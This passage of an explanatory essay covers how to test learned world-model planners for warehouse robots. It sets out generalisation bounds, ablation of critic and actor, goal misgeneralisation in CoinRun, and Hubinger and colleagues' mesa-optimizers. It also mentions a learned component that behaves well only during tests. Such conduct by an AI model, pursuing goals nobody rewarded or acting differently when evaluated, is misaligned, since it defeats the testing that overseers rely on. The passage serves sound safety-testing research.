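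The last term is the largest error among all the candidates the planner considers, so accuracy on the recorded actions is not enough. Adding candidates can raise this term but never lower it.

Their system, Fork-JEPA, reduces this error by restoring a simulator to the same state and trying a second action. These extra trials added about 0.5% to the data. Together with a training term that helps the model retain its previous state, they raised success from 86% to 100% on TwoRoom, a navigation task, and from 66% to 80% on Cube. In a world whose hidden zones respond differently to the same action, success at crossing between zones rose from 35% to 68%. Training the original model on 60% more ordinary recordings raised it only to 38%. A warehouse can't be returned exactly to an earlier state, but inaccurate restoration lowered success in the zone world by no more than 7%.

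Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, measure regret as the average loss in the probability of reaching the goal. For a plan of T steps they prove that

average regret ≤ 2 · T · c · √(largest training risk for any action),

where training risk measures the error left after training, and c depends on how common the goals are compared with the starting states. With c = 1 and a risk of 0.0001, a ten-step plan loses at most 20 percentage points. At 50 steps the limit reaches 100 points and promises nothing. In a related experiment on PushT, a task of pushing an object into place, a standard model succeeded 64% of the time at a horizon of 25 steps but only 7% at 75.

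Both results assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state, which isn't true in a building full of people. Neither result covers guardrails, which a small error can breach. A five-centimetre error barely changes the distance to a goal, but it can turn a permitted pass at 1.02 metres into a breach at 0.97. Cui and colleagues' bound is also on the average loss over starting states and goals, so the loss can still be large in a rare situation. Designers can use these bounds to see which errors matter, but they still have to measure how the robot behaves.

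### Taking out the critic and the actor

For the third test, the designers first set the critic's weight to zero and give the robot short tasks, in which every relevant consequence falls within the planner's horizon. Some loss of skill on longer tasks is normal, because the critic forecasts later consequences. The testers should look for choices that reverse when the critic's weight is zero.

Suppose the written cost within the horizon is −5 for the short aisle and −8 for the long one, but the critic adds −4 for the short aisle. The totals are −9 and −8, so the robot takes the short aisle with the critic and the long aisle without it. To check the critic, the designers can simulate the rest of the shift and add up the written cost. If the short aisle saves four more crates' worth of cost after the horizon, the critic's estimate is correct and the penalty for close passes may be too small.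 If it saves nothing more, the critic's estimate is wrong and is overriding the written objective.

The next test replaces the actor with a plain random search that uses the same cost and world model. If the search finds plans with a lower total cost that the actor never proposes, the actor's proposals are limiting what the robot does. If the robot acts directly through a trained policy, the first test will already have shown that the written objective has no effect.

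Designers can learn something different by freezing the learned parts instead of removing them. They freeze all the learned parts, change the written objective and test again, then let the critic learn and test once more. If the behaviour changes only after the critic has learned, the objective affects behaviour mainly through training, as in Byrnes's brain-like agents. A configurator needs the same test, with its weights fixed in one set of runs and free to change in another.

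### Separating the goal from what usually accompanies it

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why agents have to be tested in unfamiliar situations. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Tests on ordinary levels could not have revealed this, because reaching the end there also meant reaching the coin.

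They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of skill. Their formal definition requires a low reward and behaviour that is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by an undirected policy. In another game, an agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

The CoinRun result is directly relevant to designs with several learned parts, because the actor and critic were trained on the same reward but learned different substitutes for it. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location.

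The designers of a warehouse robot should list the features that always accompanied the objective in training, then test the robot with each one removed in turn. If every person in the recordings wore an orange vest, they should repeat the earlier tests with people in other clothes. If the robot stops or gets stuck, its world model probably can't handle the change. If it drives smoothly past a person without a vest at half a metre, its detector or critic probably responds to vests. These tests would reveal both of Byrnes's generalisation problems, the one in the learned score and the one in the critic.

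Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training rule instead. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent that ignores the coin loses little reward if the coin is nearly always at the end. Minimax training reduces the largest expected regret in any environment, so levels where the coin is elsewhere count fully however rare they are. The paper proves that this kind of misgeneralisation can't occur if training comes close to minimising that largest regret. In gridworld tests, existing minimax methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the minimax policy.

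### Could a learned part acquire aims of its own?

A critic that values the wrong location is mistaken, but it would be more serious if a learned part itself searched for ways to achieve an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call such a part a mesa-optimizer. They separate two problems: training may produce an optimiser that nobody wanted, and the optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training. A designer could therefore write a perfect cost function and the actor could still plan for something else.

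They describe their work as "still only speculative". The experiments of Langosco and colleagues make the second problem more plausible, because agents competently pursued goals that nobody had rewarded as such. But those experiments measured behaviour in small games and don't show that the networks did any internal search. An agent with just a habit of moving right would have behaved the same way.

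World-model designs may have an advantage here. The predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings, without rewards. Its predictions couldn't change those recordings, so training couldn't favour predictions that steer events. This may make the predictor less likely to develop aims than a network trained on results. The critic and the actor don't share this advantage, because their training depends directly on costs.

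The argument is weaker if the robot acts on its predictions and the world model then trains on what happened. A prediction that leads the robot into an empty corridor is easier to get right than one that leads it into a crowd, so training could start to favour predictions that lead the robot into simple situations. The advantage also shrinks if the designers train the world model for success at the task, as with MuZero, which learns its predictions together with a policy and a value estimate.

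A predictor can also carry an old objective without having any aims, as the two-step model did in the experiment with two exits.

None of these studies looked for aims inside a world model trained only to predict, so neither side has direct evidence. It seems reasonable to worry less about a frozen predictor than about a critic or actor that keeps learning, and to test all three. LeCun describes the configurator only in outline, so there will be no evidence about it until someone builds a working version.

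### What reading the objective can never reveal

An engineer can read the objective module to learn which terms it contains, how they trade off, and whether it omits a hazard the engineer has thought of. Reading it doesn't reveal what the world model will feed into it, how far the search will exploit the model's errors, or whether another part of the system chooses the action. On Wall, the planner's success rate more than doubled after the researchers corrected the training data, although the formula it minimised stayed the same. An engineer could not have predicted that improvement from the formula. A safety certificate has a similar limit because it holds only if the world model is right.

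Tests have limits too. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a breach, the designers can be about 95% confident that its breach rate is below 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs, and the result would hold only for situations like those tested. No number of clean runs could rule out a learned component that behaves well only during tests.

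If the world model keeps learning, as in AdaJEPA, the test results go out of date, so the designers have to repeat the tests after each substantial update, even if the objective hasn't changed.
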